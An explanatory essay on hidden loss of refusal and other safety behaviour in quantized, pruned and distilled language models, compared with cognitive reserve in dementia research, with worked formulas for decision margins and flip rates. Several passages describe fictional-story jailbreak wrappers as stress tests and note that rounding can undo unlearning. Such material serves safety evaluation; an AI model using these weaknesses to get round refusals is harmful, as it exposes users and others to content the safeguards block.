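# Hidden Safety Loss in Compressed Language Models and the Analogy with Cognitive Reserve

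## Compressed models and the question of hidden safety loss

A large language model produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. Its predictions depend on billions of numbers called weights, which training adjusts. Developers usually store each weight in 16 bits, or two bytes, so a model with 27 billion weights needs about 54 gigabytes of memory, far more than a phone has and more than most laptops have. Compression produces a smaller copy that fits on cheaper hardware and often runs faster there. The copy has either fewer weights than the original or slightly different ones, which introduces some error.

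Developers also train chat models to decline dangerous requests, and they test this on the full-precision original, the model as they trained it, usually with 16-bit weights. Users often run a build, which is one compressed copy made with a particular method and setting. *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (Kaya, 2026) describes the chat models on phones and laptops as usually 4-bit copies, often made by a third party who ran a single command. People usually check only the capability of these copies. A safety evaluation of the original does not automatically carry over to such a copy, so anyone who has to compress a model or approve a compressed one needs a way to find out whether it does.

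### Who makes the copies and who runs them

Much of the demand for compressed models comes from memory limits. On July 14, 2026, the Californian company PrismML (2026) announced Bonsai 27B, a compressed version of the open model Qwen3.6 27B. PrismML's *Announcing Bonsai 27B* puts the original at 54 gigabytes and a good 4-bit build at 18, while an iPhone with 12 gigabytes of memory leaves about 6 for a model. In the smallest version of Bonsai, each weight is either plus one or minus one, multiplied by a scale shared by a group of weights. This version takes 3.9 gigabytes and runs on an iPhone 17 Pro. The company reports that it keeps 90% of the original's average score across fifteen benchmarks, though the losses are uneven, with mathematics falling from 95.3 to 91.7 and tool calling from 80.0 to 66.0. None of the fifteen benchmarks measures whether the model still declines harmful requests.

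Very large models come in compressed form too. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI introduced in the same month, has 2.8 trillion weights and would fill 5.6 terabytes at 16 bits per weight. According to Kimi (2026), the company's own page, Moonshot trained it with 4-bit weights starting at the fine-tuning stage, when a model learns to follow instructions. This lets the model adapt to its coarse weights. It also makes the 4-bit model the original, so users can download the same weights that the developer trained. Other people may still convert such a release to another format, as a third party did with Moonshot's earlier Kimi K2.6, which already had 4-bit weights, when it moved the model to a different 4-bit format. According to the benchmark section of Hugging Face's *Kimi-K2.6-MXFP4* page, the score on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, fell from 89.62% to 89.05% after the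 conversion.

It is hard to say how many people run compressed models, because most of the available numbers count downloads. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) analysed the records of Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing open models, up to August 2025. Among the site's most popular models, quantized ones (the most common kind of compressed model) took 3.8% of downloads in 2024 and 12.2% in 2025. Those shares include image and speech models. They are also a rough guide to use. *The ATOM Report* (2026) explains that bots and automated pipelines fetch the same small models repeatedly, while a company that copies a model once to its own servers counts as a single download however many people it serves. *Broken on Arrival* (Patodiya, 2026) cites an internet-wide scan that found more than 320,000 self-hosted language-model services open to the public.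 Nearly half of them ran Ollama, a program that people mostly use with files of 2 to 8 bits per weight.

Most of these files are made by third parties, not by the models' developers. In Longpre and colleagues' data, three groups that repackage models for easier use accounted for over 22% of recent downloads, and Hugging Face (2026) reported in March that such intermediaries now influence much of what typical users can run. A later Hugging Face report, which Constellation Research quotes, ranks Unsloth, a community account that publishes quantized builds, as the third-largest source of derivative models. The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), a second-hand summary of that report, states that Qwen itself published 54 of the 28,531 conversions of its models to GGUF, the file format that Ollama uses. If that is right, Qwen's own safety tests directly cover almost none of these GGUF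 files.

### Four kinds of compression

Quantization stores each weight in fewer bits by rounding it to one of a few allowed values. Four bits can distinguish sixteen values. If a group of five weights runs from −0.60 to 0.90, sixteen evenly spaced values over that range leave fifteen gaps, so the step between neighbours is 1.50 / 15 = 0.10. To round a weight, the software subtracts the minimum, divides by the step and takes the nearest whole number. The file stores that number, from 0 to 15, as the weight's code. To recover an approximate weight, the software multiplies the code by the step and adds the minimum back.

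| Original weight | Distance from minimum, in steps | Stored code | Weight in the build | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.60 | 0.0 | 0 | −0.60 | 0.00 |
| −0.23 | 3.7 | 4 | −0.20 | +0.03 |
| 0.04 | 6.4 | 6 | 0.00 | −0.04 |
| 0.31 | 9.1 | 9 | 0.30 | −0.01 |
| 0.90 | 15.0 | 15 | 0.90 | 0.00 |

The file must also store the minimum and the step for each group. Real groups have more than five weights. The main format in Kaya's experiments stores these two numbers once for every 64 weights, for a total of 4.5 bits per weight. A single extreme weight makes the grid coarser for its whole group. If the largest weight above were 2.40 instead of 0.90, the step would double to 0.20 and 0.31 would become 0.40, raising the error from 0.01 to 0.09.

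The effect of these rounding errors depends on the input. A layer of the network multiplies its weights by incoming numbers and adds up the products. If all five inputs are 1, the original weights give 0.42 and the rounded ones give 0.40, since the errors partly cancel. If the inputs are 1, 2, −2, 1 and 1, the original weights give 0.07 and the rounded ones give 0.20, because the errors add up. A build can therefore closely match the original on most text but differ from it on a particular kind. Calibrated methods try to limit this by first running sample text through the model, then taking more care with the weights that matter most for that text. Patodiya describes one common version, the importance matrix, which records how strongly the sample text activates different parts of the network and counts rounding errors more heavily in the parts it activates most.

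Pruning removes parts of a trained model. Some methods set individual weights to zero, often half of them, based on a formula that rates their importance. Others remove whole attention heads (the components that relate one word to others in the text) or layers. Scattered zeros save memory or time only if the software or chip can skip them, so some methods impose a regular pattern, such as two zeros in every four weights. Removing larger blocks makes the model faster even on ordinary hardware, but doing it in one pass lowers quality much more, according to *UNICOMP* (von Rad, Cao and Geiger, 2026), a comparison of seven compression techniques.

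Low-rank truncation shrinks the large tables of weights, or matrices, that make up each layer. The singular value decomposition splits a matrix into a sum of simple components, sorted from strongest to weakest. Truncation keeps the strongest *r* and discards the rest. For example, a matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns holds about 16.8 million numbers. Its strongest 512 components can be stored as two thin matrices that together hold 2 × 4,096 × 512, or about 4.2 million numbers, a quarter as many. The discarded components contribute least to the matrix as a whole, but they may matter more to a behaviour that the model needs only occasionally.

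Distillation trains a smaller model, the student, to match the probabilities that a larger model, the teacher, gives to each possible next word, and sometimes to match the teacher's internal activity. Von Rad and colleagues note that where training a student from scratch would cost too much, developers now prune the original model and then distil the original into the pruned version. In distillation, unlike in the other three methods, the training text largely determines what survives. If that text contains few harmful requests, the student gets few examples of the teacher refusing them.

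### What a tester can measure

The usual check on a build is perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts reference text. It is the exponential of the average negative log-probability that the model gives to each actual next piece of text. A model that always gave the right piece a probability of one quarter would have a perplexity of 4. In Kaya's measurements on harmless replies, the standard 4-bit build of Llama-3.2-3B, a small model from Meta, lost 0.038 in average log-probability, a rise in perplexity of about 4%. The 8-bit build had no measurable loss.

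Perplexity on harmless text doesn't show whether a model refuses harmful requests, so safety has to be measured separately. The refusal rate is the share of harmful requests that a model declines. A model that refuses everything would get a perfect score, so careful testers also measure over-refusal, the declining of harmless requests. For this, Kaya used 250 safe prompts from a test called XSTest and 210 harmless requests in the style of jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get around a model's refusals.

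Testers often have thousands of replies to label, too many for people to read, so they use a judge, another language model that reads each request and reply and decides whether the reply complies. Judges make mistakes, and these can be biased in one direction. Kaya's judge agreed with human labels on 78% to 90% of replies, depending on the model under test. For one of the three models, it found harmful content in 21.1% of replies, while the human labels implied 38.3%. Much of the gap seems to come from replies that a length limit cut off just as they began to comply. By contrast, GPT-4o matched the human labels on 97% of the 200 items in von Rad and colleagues' validation sample. The accuracy of a refusal rate depends on the judge, so the judge has to be checked for each kind of test.

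Compression might also affect safety properties other than refusal. It might change a model's biases, such as how readily it accepts a stereotype or favours one group over another. It might make the model less truthful, and so more likely to invent facts or agree with a user who is wrong. It might also make the model follow instructions less faithfully, which becomes a safety problem once the model acts on files or accounts. An agent that overlooks the words "do not delete anything" can do harm even if nothing in the request called for refusal. The 1-bit Bonsai's average on two instruction-following benchmarks fell from 78.4 to 65.8, although those benchmarks do not test dangerous situations.

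The last property is that unwanted knowledge stays removed. Developers sometimes retrain a model so that it can no longer reproduce private data or dangerous technical detail. If the retraining changes each weight only slightly, rounding can undo it. On the grid above, a change from 0.04 to 0.02 disappears because both values round to 0.00. Compression can damage one of these properties without damaging the others, and good scores on knowledge tests do not guarantee that any of them has survived.

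### Masked and unmeasured damage

A similar-looking problem occurs in medicine. Some people do well on tests of memory and reasoning even though disease has already damaged their brains considerably, and they may decline quickly once symptoms appear. Cognitive reserve is the property that lets a brain perform better than its degree of damage would predict. By analogy, a language model might have more capacity than an ordinary safety test requires, and compression might use up part of the surplus. The compressed model would keep passing the test until a further burden, perhaps a cleverly worded request or a second round of compression, used up the rest. Whether compressed models lose safety in this way affects how they should be tested, because a loss can also stay hidden in a much simpler way.

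Patodiya's study contains a clear case of the plainer kind, though it concerns coding and not safety. In August 2026 Patodiya ran all 305 eligible builds from 15 model lines in Ollama's official library on 164 short programming tasks. Seven builds were effectively useless. Six of these solved no tasks, and the seventh solved six. All seven ran without crashing and produced text at normal speed. Patodiya rebuilt five of them from the original weights and found that the files were not corrupt, because the rebuilt weights matched the published ones exactly. Plain rounding at 2 or 3 bits had ruined these small models. For one of them, using an importance matrix raised the score at three settings from zero to between 76 and 113 tasks. Neither the library's pages nor the files recorded any functional test.

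This is unmeasured damage, meaning that an ordinary direct test would show it but nobody ran one. Such a test can be quick; Patodiya's first screen of fifteen tasks needs about 30 seconds of text generation per build. An average score can also leave damage unmeasured. *Language model capabilities fail in a shared, predictable order under compression* (2026) found that pruning and quantization remove rare answers first, so an overall score, which mostly reflects common knowledge, understates the loss. Questions about the rare answers would reveal it without any special burden. The study did not test safety-critical uses, so it is unknown whether refusals of unusual requests follow the same pattern.

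Masked damage is damage that ordinary direct tests miss because the system still has enough spare capacity to pass them. Suppose a model refuses a request whenever its decision margin, the amount by which it prefers refusing to complying, is above zero. For plain harmful requests, the original model has a margin of 5 and the compressed model has a margin of 2. Both refuse every time, so testing more plain requests would not reveal the damage. Wrapping the same requests in a fictional story lowers the margin by 3 in both models. The original still refuses, with a margin of 2, but the compressed model's margin falls to −1 and it complies. To find this damage in advance, a tester has to deliberately add a burden, such as the fictional story, or measure the margin itself.

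The boundary depends on what counts as an ordinary test. For a team that already runs jailbreak prompts on every build, the weakness in this example would show up in the routine results. But confusing the two kinds of damage leads to practical mistakes. A team that suspects masked damage everywhere may design elaborate stress tests for a build that fails the simplest direct test. A team that thinks only of missing tests may keep adding plain requests, see the build pass them all, and approve it too confidently. Only builds that match their originals on direct tests and then fail sooner under the same added burden would support the comparison with the brain. A report that a build lost its refusals unnoticed doesn't support it if nobody had tested for them. Masked damage is easier to check for in a model than in a patient, because the undamaged original is usually still available.

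## What cognitive reserve research found

The term "reserve" comes from *Clinical, pathological, and neurochemical changes in dementia* (Katzman, Terry and colleagues, 1988), an autopsy study of 137 nursing home residents whose average age was 85.5. The residents had taken tests of memory, mental status and daily functioning while alive, so the researchers could compare each person's abilities with the state of their brain. Of the residents, 78% had dementia and 55% had typical Alzheimer's disease.

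Ten residents had scored in the top fifth of the home, at least as well as the best residents with healthy brains, but their brains showed mild Alzheimer's disease. They had many plaques, the protein deposits that mark the disease, with counts 80% of those in residents who had dementia from Alzheimer's. Their brains were also heavier than those of other residents of the same age and contained more large neurons.

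Katzman and colleagues offered two explanations. The ten might have been in an early stage of the disease and not yet have lost their large neurons, or they might have started life with larger brains and more neurons, and so have had more to lose before anyone noticed. Only the second explanation involves reserve, and an autopsy can't easily separate the two because it happens only once.

It is also unclear how well preserved such people were. *Clinico-pathologic studies in dementia*, a smaller autopsy study, covered 28 elderly people who had taken tests every year. Nine of them did not have dementia shortly before they died, and six of those nine had the brain changes of Alzheimer's disease. Five of the six had declined on their yearly tests, though too mildly for a diagnosis. Comparing their scores with their own earlier ones revealed the decline, so at least part of the damage was unmeasured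 rather than masked. Clinicians also use challenge tests, which deliberately make a memory task harder, to look for losses that ordinary tests miss.

### Brain reserve and cognitive reserve

The neuropsychologist Paul Satz turned the second explanation into a threshold theory in 1993. He proposed that each person has a brain capacity that depends on things like brain size and the number of connections between neurons. Damage reduces this capacity, and symptoms appear once it falls below a critical level. If two people suffer the same damage, only one may develop symptoms because the other started with more capacity.

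Stern (2002), in *What is cognitive reserve?*, called this a passive model and contrasted it with an active one, in which the brain copes with damage by using its networks more efficiently or by using other networks. Under the active model, two people with equally large brains could tolerate different amounts of damage. Medaglia, Pasqualetti and colleagues (2016), in *Brain and Cognitive Reserve*, compared passive reserve to a computer's hardware and active reserve to its software, but warned that the division is artificial because the two depend on each other in a brain.

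Researchers used these terms loosely for years, so Stern (2018) and an international workgroup drew up consensus definitions. A later version appears in Stern (2025), *A framework for concepts of reserve and resilience in aging*. "Cognitive reserve" means performing better than the damage to the brain would predict, "brain reserve" means the physical state of the brain at a given time, and "brain maintenance" means that the brain has changed little over the years. Maintenance is easy to overlook, but a person who does well in old age may have less damage rather than a special tolerance for it.

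Brain reserve is a closer parallel for compressed models than cognitive reserve, because rounding a model's weights does not make it learn another way to do the task. However, when researchers remove some attention heads from GPT-2, an early language model, other heads partly take over their function.

### Why a later start could mean a faster decline

Two hypothetical patients show why, under the theory, a later start to decline means a faster decline. Anna has little reserve and Ben has more. In both, damage begins at age 65 and grows by 5 points a year until it reaches 100 at age 85. Both score 100 on a memory test while they are healthy. Anna's score starts to fall when her damage passes 50, and Ben's when his passes 75. When damage reaches 100, both score zero because too little healthy tissue is left for reserve to help. Their doctor diagnoses dementia at a score of 60.

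| Age | Damage (both) | Anna's score | Ben's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 25 | 100 | 100 |
| 75 | 50 | 100 | 100 |
| 79 | 70 | 60 (diagnosis) | 100 |
| 80 | 75 | 50 | 100 |
| 82 | 85 | 30 | 60 (diagnosis) |
| 85 | 100 | 0 | 0 |

At 75, Anna and Ben have identical scores, although Anna is about to decline and Ben won't start to for another five years. Anna then loses her 100 points over ten years, or 10 points a year, while Ben loses his over five years, or 20 points a year. Each scores 60 on the day of diagnosis, but Ben's damage is 85 by then and Anna's is only 70. Ben's score reaches zero three years after his diagnosis, compared with six years for Anna.

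The threshold alone explains the later start, but the faster decline requires a further assumption that reserve stops helping once the damage is severe. If Ben's score instead fell by 2 points for every point of damage above his threshold, as Anna's does, he would start declining later and then lose 10 points a year, like her. (Damage that speeds up with age would also make his decline steeper, because damage would be building up faster by the time he starts to decline.) So a study that finds no difference in the rate of decline counts against the further assumption, but not necessarily against reserve.

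### Evidence from people followed over time

*Education delays accelerated decline on a memory test* (Hall, Derby and colleagues, 2007) tested both predictions, using years of schooling as a proxy for reserve. The researchers studied 117 people who developed dementia during the Bronx Aging Study and had taken a memory test every year. They fitted a change-point model, which describes each person's scores with one line for the slow early decline and a steeper line for the later decline, and estimates when the faster decline begins. Each extra year of schooling delayed this change point by 0.21 years, or about two and a half months, and made the later decline steeper by 0.10 points a year.

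The American Academy of Neurology's press release on the study, *Educated People Who Develop Dementia Lose Memory at Faster Rate* (2007), gives the example of two people who are both diagnosed with dementia at 85. The one with 4 years of schooling begins the faster decline at about 79. The one with 16 years begins it at about 81 and then declines 50% faster. This is the same pattern as in Anna and Ben, but the study was small and its participants were born between 1894 and 1908. Everyone in the analysis also developed dementia, and the example counts back from the diagnosis. It therefore shows that the faster decline began closer to diagnosis in better-educated people, but not that they became ill at a later age.

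Clouston, Glymour and Muñiz Terrera (2015), in *Educational inequalities in aging-related declines in fluid cognition*, used a much larger sample of 9,401 Americans aged 55 or over, who took a 35-point test of memory and attention about every two years for up to 17 years. The researchers also looked for a change point in each person's scores, where decline became faster, and included people who never developed dementia. Each additional year of education went with a 2% lower risk, at any given time, of starting the faster decline (hazard ratio 0.98, 95% confidence interval 0.96 to 0.99). If this association were the same for every year of schooling, 12 more years would correspond to a risk about 22% lower.

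The evidence for the second prediction was weaker. Letting the speed of decline depend on education did not improve the model's fit to the data. The researchers' method for identifying onset also picked out only 44.3% of the people who later reported a new dementia diagnosis, though it correctly ruled out 89.3% of the others. Some of the apparent errors may be people with undiagnosed dementia. Still, such an imprecise marker of onset would make a modest difference in the rate of decline hard to detect.

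Muniz Terrera, Minett and colleagues (2013), in *Education associated with a delayed onset of terminal decline*, measured time backwards from death instead of diagnosis. They studied people over 75 in Cambridge, England, whom interviewers visited at intervals for up to 21 years. Those who had left school later entered their final, faster cognitive decline later, and so spent slightly less time in it before they died.

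The link between education and the risk of dementia rests on far more data. Meng and D’Arcy (2012), in *Education and Dementia in the Context of the Cognitive Reserve Hypothesis*, reviewed 133 articles covering 437,477 people and pooled the results of 69 studies. People with low education had 2.61 times the odds of dementia in studies that counted existing cases, and 1.88 times the odds in studies that counted new cases. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so if 10% of a well-educated group had dementia, an odds ratio of 2.61 would mean that about 22% of the less educated group had it. The figure for new cases is probably the better guide to whether education protects people, because counts of existing cases also depend on how long people live after they become ill, and because a statistical test found signs of missing studies only among those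 that counted existing cases.

These findings concern the period before diagnosis or the chance of receiving one. *Cognitive reserve and its impact on cognitive and functional abilities* (Gamble, Clare and colleagues, 2025) is the largest recent study of what happens after diagnosis. The researchers followed 1,537 people in Britain with mild to moderate dementia, 851 of whom were still taking part two years later. They measured reserve by combining education, occupation and leisure activities. At the start, each additional unit of reserve was associated with 1.43 more points on a 100-point cognitive test. The scores of people with more reserve then fell faster, by an extra 0.37 points a year per unit.

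At that rate the head start would take almost four years to disappear, and people with more reserve were still ahead after two years. Education alone gave a similar pattern, with smaller effects. This matters because Gamble and colleagues recorded leisure activities after the diagnosis, when the disease may already have forced people to give some of them up. People with more reserve came to depend on their carers more quickly, but the researchers did not find that they declined faster in everyday tasks or quality of life.

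### Results that do not fit

If reserve delays symptoms, we might expect patients with more of it to be diagnosed at an older age. In *Cognitive Reserve as a Predictor of Age of Onset and Cognitive Decline*, Marmor, Vakil and colleagues (2025) examined the records of 642 people over 65 with Alzheimer's disease and found no significant correlation between reserve and age at diagnosis. They then divided the patients by schooling. More education was associated with a later diagnosis among the 442 patients with nine years or more, but not among the 141 with eight years or less. Because the researchers made this division after finding no overall correlation, this difference is better treated as a hypothesis for another study to test. In both groups, more education was associated with a steeper decline.

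It is unclear how much the missing correlation counts against the theory. Anna and Ben both began to accumulate damage at 65. Meng and D'Arcy point out that if the disease instead starts at very different ages in different people and develops slowly, reserve may have little or no visible effect on the age at which symptoms appear. They listed the lack of a visible effect among the theory's predictions, while Marmor and colleagues had set out to confirm that there was one. If the theory's supporters can derive either result from it, age at diagnosis is a weak test.

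Findings on the speed of decline conflict more directly. Practical Neurology's *Level of Education Shown Not to Correlate to Rate of Cognitive Decline* (2019) reports a study in which decline sped up an average of 1.8 years before diagnosis, regardless of education. *Associations between Brain Reserve Proxies and Clinical Progression in Alzheimer’s Disease Dementia* likewise found that cognitive reserve played no significant part in how the disease progressed after diagnosis, once the analysis accounted for other factors. The introduction to *Effect of cognitive reserve on amnestic mild cognitive impairment* cites three earlier studies in which people with high reserve declined faster, three in which they declined more slowly and three that found no difference. It suggests that the results differ because the studies covered different diseases at different stages.

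The stage could well matter. Vadikolias, Tsiakiri-Vatamidis and colleagues (2012), in *Mild cognitive impairment*, followed 32 people whose memory problems were too mild to count as dementia. Over a year, the average score on a picture-naming test fell from 43.0 to 38.9 among the 18 less educated people and stayed at 51.7 among the 14 more educated people. Vadikolias and colleagues took the slower decline of the more educated group as support for reserve, just as Hall and colleagues had taken a faster decline. Both readings can be right, because Anna gets worse between 75 and 80 while Ben stays the same, and after 80 Ben declines faster than she does. But almost any rate of decline can be taken as support for reserve unless researchers can tell which side of the threshold a patient is on. That requires a measure of the damage that does not rely on symptoms, which most of these studies lacked.

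### Does reserve explain anything?

One objection is that education is a poor stand-in for reserve. Simfukwe, An and Youn (2025), in *Mechanisms and Impact of Cognitive Reserve in Normal Aging and Alzheimer’s Disease*, note that years of schooling don't reflect teaching quality or later learning, and that reading and vocabulary tests tend to predict dementia better. More able children may also stay in school longer, and Clouston and colleagues could not adjust for childhood ability.

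Wealth is another possible explanation for the link between education and lower dementia risk. Williams, Kuhn and colleagues (2025) systematically reviewed 18 studies that tracked people's social and economic position over their lives. In one, education had no direct effect on dementia risk and seemed to act through greater wealth and better health. In another, low wealth strongly predicted dementia, while education gave no protection. Education might also prevent brain damage rather than help people tolerate it. The introduction to *Reevaluating the Role of Education in Cognitive Decline and Brain Aging* mentions studies that found less disease in the brains of better-educated older people, which would be brain maintenance rather than reserve.

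The best reply to this objection is to measure the damage as well. Simfukwe and colleagues describe a study by Gazes and colleagues that followed changes in brain structure and mental abilities over five years. People with more education or a higher IQ declined less, even after the researchers allowed for the structural changes. This finding is closer to what the theory claims than a link between schooling and diagnosis is, but it depends on the scans having picked up all the damage that matters.

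Nilsson and Lövdén (2018) build on that weakness in *Naming is not explaining*, arguing that cognitive reserve can't explain why people perform better than expected if it just means performing better than expected. Researchers often predict a person's test score from brain scans, subtract the prediction from the actual score and call the remainder cognitive reserve. If the scans predict a score of 70 and the person scores 82, the person's reserve is 12. If a better scanner then shows that this person has unusually healthy blood vessels, which raises the prediction to 80, the reserve drops to 2, although nothing about the person has changed. Brain imaging explains not much more than 40% of the differences in mental performance among older adults, so the remainder is large and could contain almost anything.

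Nilsson and Lövdén also reject combining education, occupation and similar facts into a score and calling the score reserve. According to the theory, education is a cause of reserve, and a score built from possible causes does not show whether they produced any reserve. Gamble and colleagues later used such a score.

Defenders can answer that the remainder is useful if it predicts something new, such as how quickly a person declines over the next few years. Simfukwe and colleagues regard it as statistical evidence of resilience for a similar reason. A successful prediction would show that the remainder is more than noise, though not what it consists of. Nilsson and Lövdén themselves consider the idea of reserve very useful for guiding research. They suggest measuring reserve directly, for example by recording which strategies people use to memorise a list and testing whether some strategies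 hold up better as the brain changes.

The same mistake is easy to make with compressed models. If a model still refuses harmful requests after compression, saying that the original had safety reserve adds nothing unless someone measured the reserve separately. Measuring it separately is at least possible with a model, because a tester can calculate the error that compression added to the weights and measure the original's decision margin before compressing it.

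### Reserve in mathematical and simulated networks

Medaglia and colleagues share the worry that reserve is often a placeholder for a mechanism that nobody has found. They propose to look for one with network control theory, a branch of engineering that studies how inputs at a few points can steer a whole network. In its simplest form the activity of the brain follows the equation

x(t + 1) = A x(t) + B u(t)

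where x(t) lists the activity of every brain region at time t, A contains the strengths of the connections between regions, u(t) is an input, and B specifies which regions receive it. From A and B one can calculate how much input energy it takes to move the brain from one pattern of activity to another. Regions with high average controllability can move the brain into nearby, easily reached states with little effort. Regions with high modal controllability can move it into states that are hard to reach. A third measure, boundary controllability, concerns the ability to join or separate groups of regions.

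Gu and colleagues had earlier applied these measures to scans of the connections in healthy brains. Average controllability was highest in regions that are active at rest, and modal controllability was highest in regions that people use for difficult tasks. Medaglia and colleagues suggest that a brain with many intact regions of high modal controllability would adapt more easily to new demands or to damage. If they are right, a brain could lose some of these regions and still handle everyday tasks, and the loss would show only under a heavier load. That would be a physical basis for masked damage, but it is still a hypothesis, and it relies on a linear equation that the researchers present as a simplification of a nonlinear brain.

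A simulation in Rowan's *Effects of Compensation, Connectivity and Tau in a Computational Model* (2011) comes closer to the idea of a sudden collapse. Rowan built a network of 1,600 artificial neurons with 200 connections each and stored ten patterns in it. To test its memory, he presented a noisy version of a pattern and measured how closely the network's response matched the complete one. He then deleted connections in small steps, and after each step a rule strengthened every neuron's remaining connections to make up for the lost input. With this compensation, the network kept working through considerably more deletion than without it, and its performance then declined smoothly.

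Rowan also tried a form of damage modelled on tau, a protein that forms tangles inside neurons in Alzheimer's disease and blocks their signals. He muted the output of some neurons rather than deleting connections, muted their neighbours a little less, and started new damage close to the old. He ran this in a network of 800 neurons, again with compensation. Memory held up well at first, then collapsed within a single step. It recovered slowly, but only to a fraction of its earlier level. The timing of the collapse differed between runs, but its course was almost the same.

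Rowan's experiment doesn't establish that compensation hides damage until the network fails suddenly. He used compensation with both kinds of damage, and only one led to a sudden failure, so the kind of damage clearly mattered. He does not describe a run with tau damage and no compensation, which would be needed to separate the effect of the damage from the effect of compensation. He did show that compensation can go wrong. When the rule relied only on the oldest stored patterns, the network failed much earlier than when it relied on recent or randomly chosen ones.

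### Acceleration or collapse

In the human studies, decline accelerates over several years rather than as a sudden collapse. The faster decline began roughly four to six years before diagnosis in the worked example from Hall and colleagues' study, 5.6 years before on average in Clouston and colleagues' data, and 1.8 years before in the study that Practical Neurology reports. After diagnosis, the average score in Gamble and colleagues' sample fell from 68.6 to 66.4 to 64.6 over two years, or about 2 points out of 100 each year. The true loss may be greater, since the people who declined most were probably more likely to drop out.

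Some individuals may still decline abruptly. Gamble and colleagues cite brain-imaging studies in which people with high reserve declined steeply towards the end of the disease. Averages can also hide sharp drops when people have them at different ages, which is why Rowan plotted his runs one by one. Researchers who test people every year or two can't distinguish a fall that takes a month from one that takes a year.

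This last problem is worse for compressed models. For a model, the counterpart of a patient's advancing disease is the dose, which is the size of the error that compression adds to the weights. Developers usually choose from only a few settings, such as 8, 4, 3 and 2 bits per weight, and the error grows a great deal between the lower ones. Similarly, someone who tested Ben only at 80 and 85 would see his score fall from 100 to 0 and might well call it a collapse, although he had lost 20 points every year.

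## How much error a safety decision can absorb

The decision margin measures how much more likely a language model's choice is than the alternative. It is the closest equivalent to cognitive reserve that a tester can calculate directly. One way to calculate it is to take two possible next words, such as one that starts a refusal and one that starts a compliant answer, and subtract the natural logarithm of the second word's probability from the natural logarithm of the first's. At a margin of 0, the two words are equally likely. At 1, the refusing word is about 2.7 times as likely as the other, and at 3 it is about 20 times as likely.

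### A formula for the chance of refusing

A clever wording lowers the margin, compression may lower it too, and individual requests scatter around the average. A simple formula combines all of this:

chance of refusing = Φ((m − s) / σ)

Here m is the average margin on plain harmful requests, s is how much an added stress lowers it, and σ is the noise, the typical distance between one request's margin and the average. Φ is the normal distribution function, which gives the share of a bell curve below a given number of standard deviations from the mean. It is 50% at 0, 84% at 1 and 97.7% at 2.

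Suppose, using invented numbers, that σ is 1 and compression cuts the average margin from 4 to 2.5. The refusal rate on plain requests falls only from 99.997%, which is Φ(4), to 99.4%, which is Φ(2.5). A tester who tries 100 plain requests has a 54% chance of seeing the compressed model refuse them all. Now suppose that placing the request in a fictional story lowers the margin by 2 in both models. The original refuses 97.7% of the time, which is Φ(2), and the compressed model only 69.1%, which is Φ(0.5). The same 1.5 loss of margin lowers the refusal rate by less than one percentage point in the plain test and by almost 29 in the stress test, because Φ is nearly flat at large margins and steepest near zero.

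A large enough plain test could detect the damage in this example. Out of 10,000 plain requests, the build would comply with about 62 and the original with none or one. With noise, whether damage counts as masked depends partly on how many prompts the tester can run.

The formula assumes that the scatter follows a bell curve, that a stress lowers the margin equally in both models, and that the model chooses between only two options. In a proper test, researchers have to measure the margins and the noise first and then predict which decisions change. As with cognitive reserve, they can't infer the margin from the performance it is meant to explain.

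### Do decisions with small margins change first?

The closest test of this kind concerns reward models, which developers use to score a chat model's answers, either to train the chat model or to pick the best of several replies. The margin is the difference between the scores of two answers. Shewale, Kumar and Yadav (2026), in *The Vulnerability Window*, compared eight reward models with their 4-bit copies. On 2,985 pairs of answers, between 1.1% and 12.3% of the choices flipped, depending on the model and the method. The formula they tested was

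chance of a flip = Φ(−|m| / σ)

where |m| is the size of the original's margin and σ is the standard deviation of the change that compression makes to the margins. For a model that refuses at first, this is the refusal formula with no added stress, turned round to give the chance of no longer refusing. It predicts a flip half the time at a tie and 2.3% of the time when the margin is twice σ.

In all 30 combinations of model and method, at least 88.9% of the flips happened at margins below twice σ. Shewale and colleagues estimated σ on half of the pairs and tested the formula's predictions on the other half. The formula predicted too many flips in all 30 combinations, typically by 20% to 45%, and they could not explain why. Overestimating the number of flips is at least more cautious than underestimating it.

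The formula failed for some language models used as judges. These models read two answers and reply "A" or "B", and their margin is the difference between the scores of those two words. For a 4-bit copy of Qwen2.5-3B, the formula predicted flips in 23.6% of comparisons, but 37.6% actually flipped. Many of these flips occurred at margins of three to five times σ, where a bell curve allows almost none. This failure matters more for safety than the success with reward models, because a chat model also decides whether to refuse by choosing its next word. The test covered only three judge models, and the formula predicted too few flips in two of the six combinations, but this is still a reason not to use it to predict an exact refusal rate.

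The bell curve did better in *Quantizing Diffusion LLMs under Parallel Decoding* (2026), which tested two diffusion language models. These models fill in many words at once instead of writing from left to right. Across about 100,000 word choices in each model, the curve's predictions differed from the observed flip rate by an average of 0.1 percentage points in one model and 0.8 in the other. At margins below 0.1, 47% and 51% of the choices flipped, close to the 50% that the formula predicts. However, this was an easier test because the researchers fitted the curve's width to the same flips it was tested on.

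The ranking of decisions by margin is more dependable than the exact curve. In pairs where one reward-model choice flipped and the other didn't, comparing their margins identified the flipped one 92.7% of the time, and every formula based on the margin gave the same ranking. Hua, Lotfi and Chen (2026) found a similar pattern in biased answers, where uncertain responses were 3 to 11 times more likely to change after quantization.

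### How many decisions lie near a tie

If small margins are where flips happen, the number of flips should depend on how many decisions have small margins. Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, derived this relation and checked it on 802 compressed or otherwise altered copies of 19 open models. For small errors,

flip rate ≈ ½ × density of margins at zero × average size of the shift

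The density is the share of decisions near a tie, per unit of margin. Suppose that 2% of a model's decisions have a margin between 0 and 0.1, so the density is 0.2. If compression moves margins by 0.3 on average, about ½ × 0.2 × 0.3, or 3%, of decisions flip. If only 0.1% of decisions were in that range, the same compression would flip about 0.15% of decisions. The formula includes ½ because only a shift towards the tie can flip a decision, and near a tie compression moved margins down about as often as up. Across 372 copies, the median share of downward shifts was 50.4%.

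The relation fails when the error is large. At 2 bits per weight, 94% to 100% of the word choices changed in Felicio's data. The relation also accounts for only the two leading words, but some choices flip because a third word overtakes both. Refusals might be prone to such flips because a reply can start to comply in many ways. Felicio measured choices in maths problems, exam questions and encyclopaedia text, so the density of margins for refusals is still unknown.

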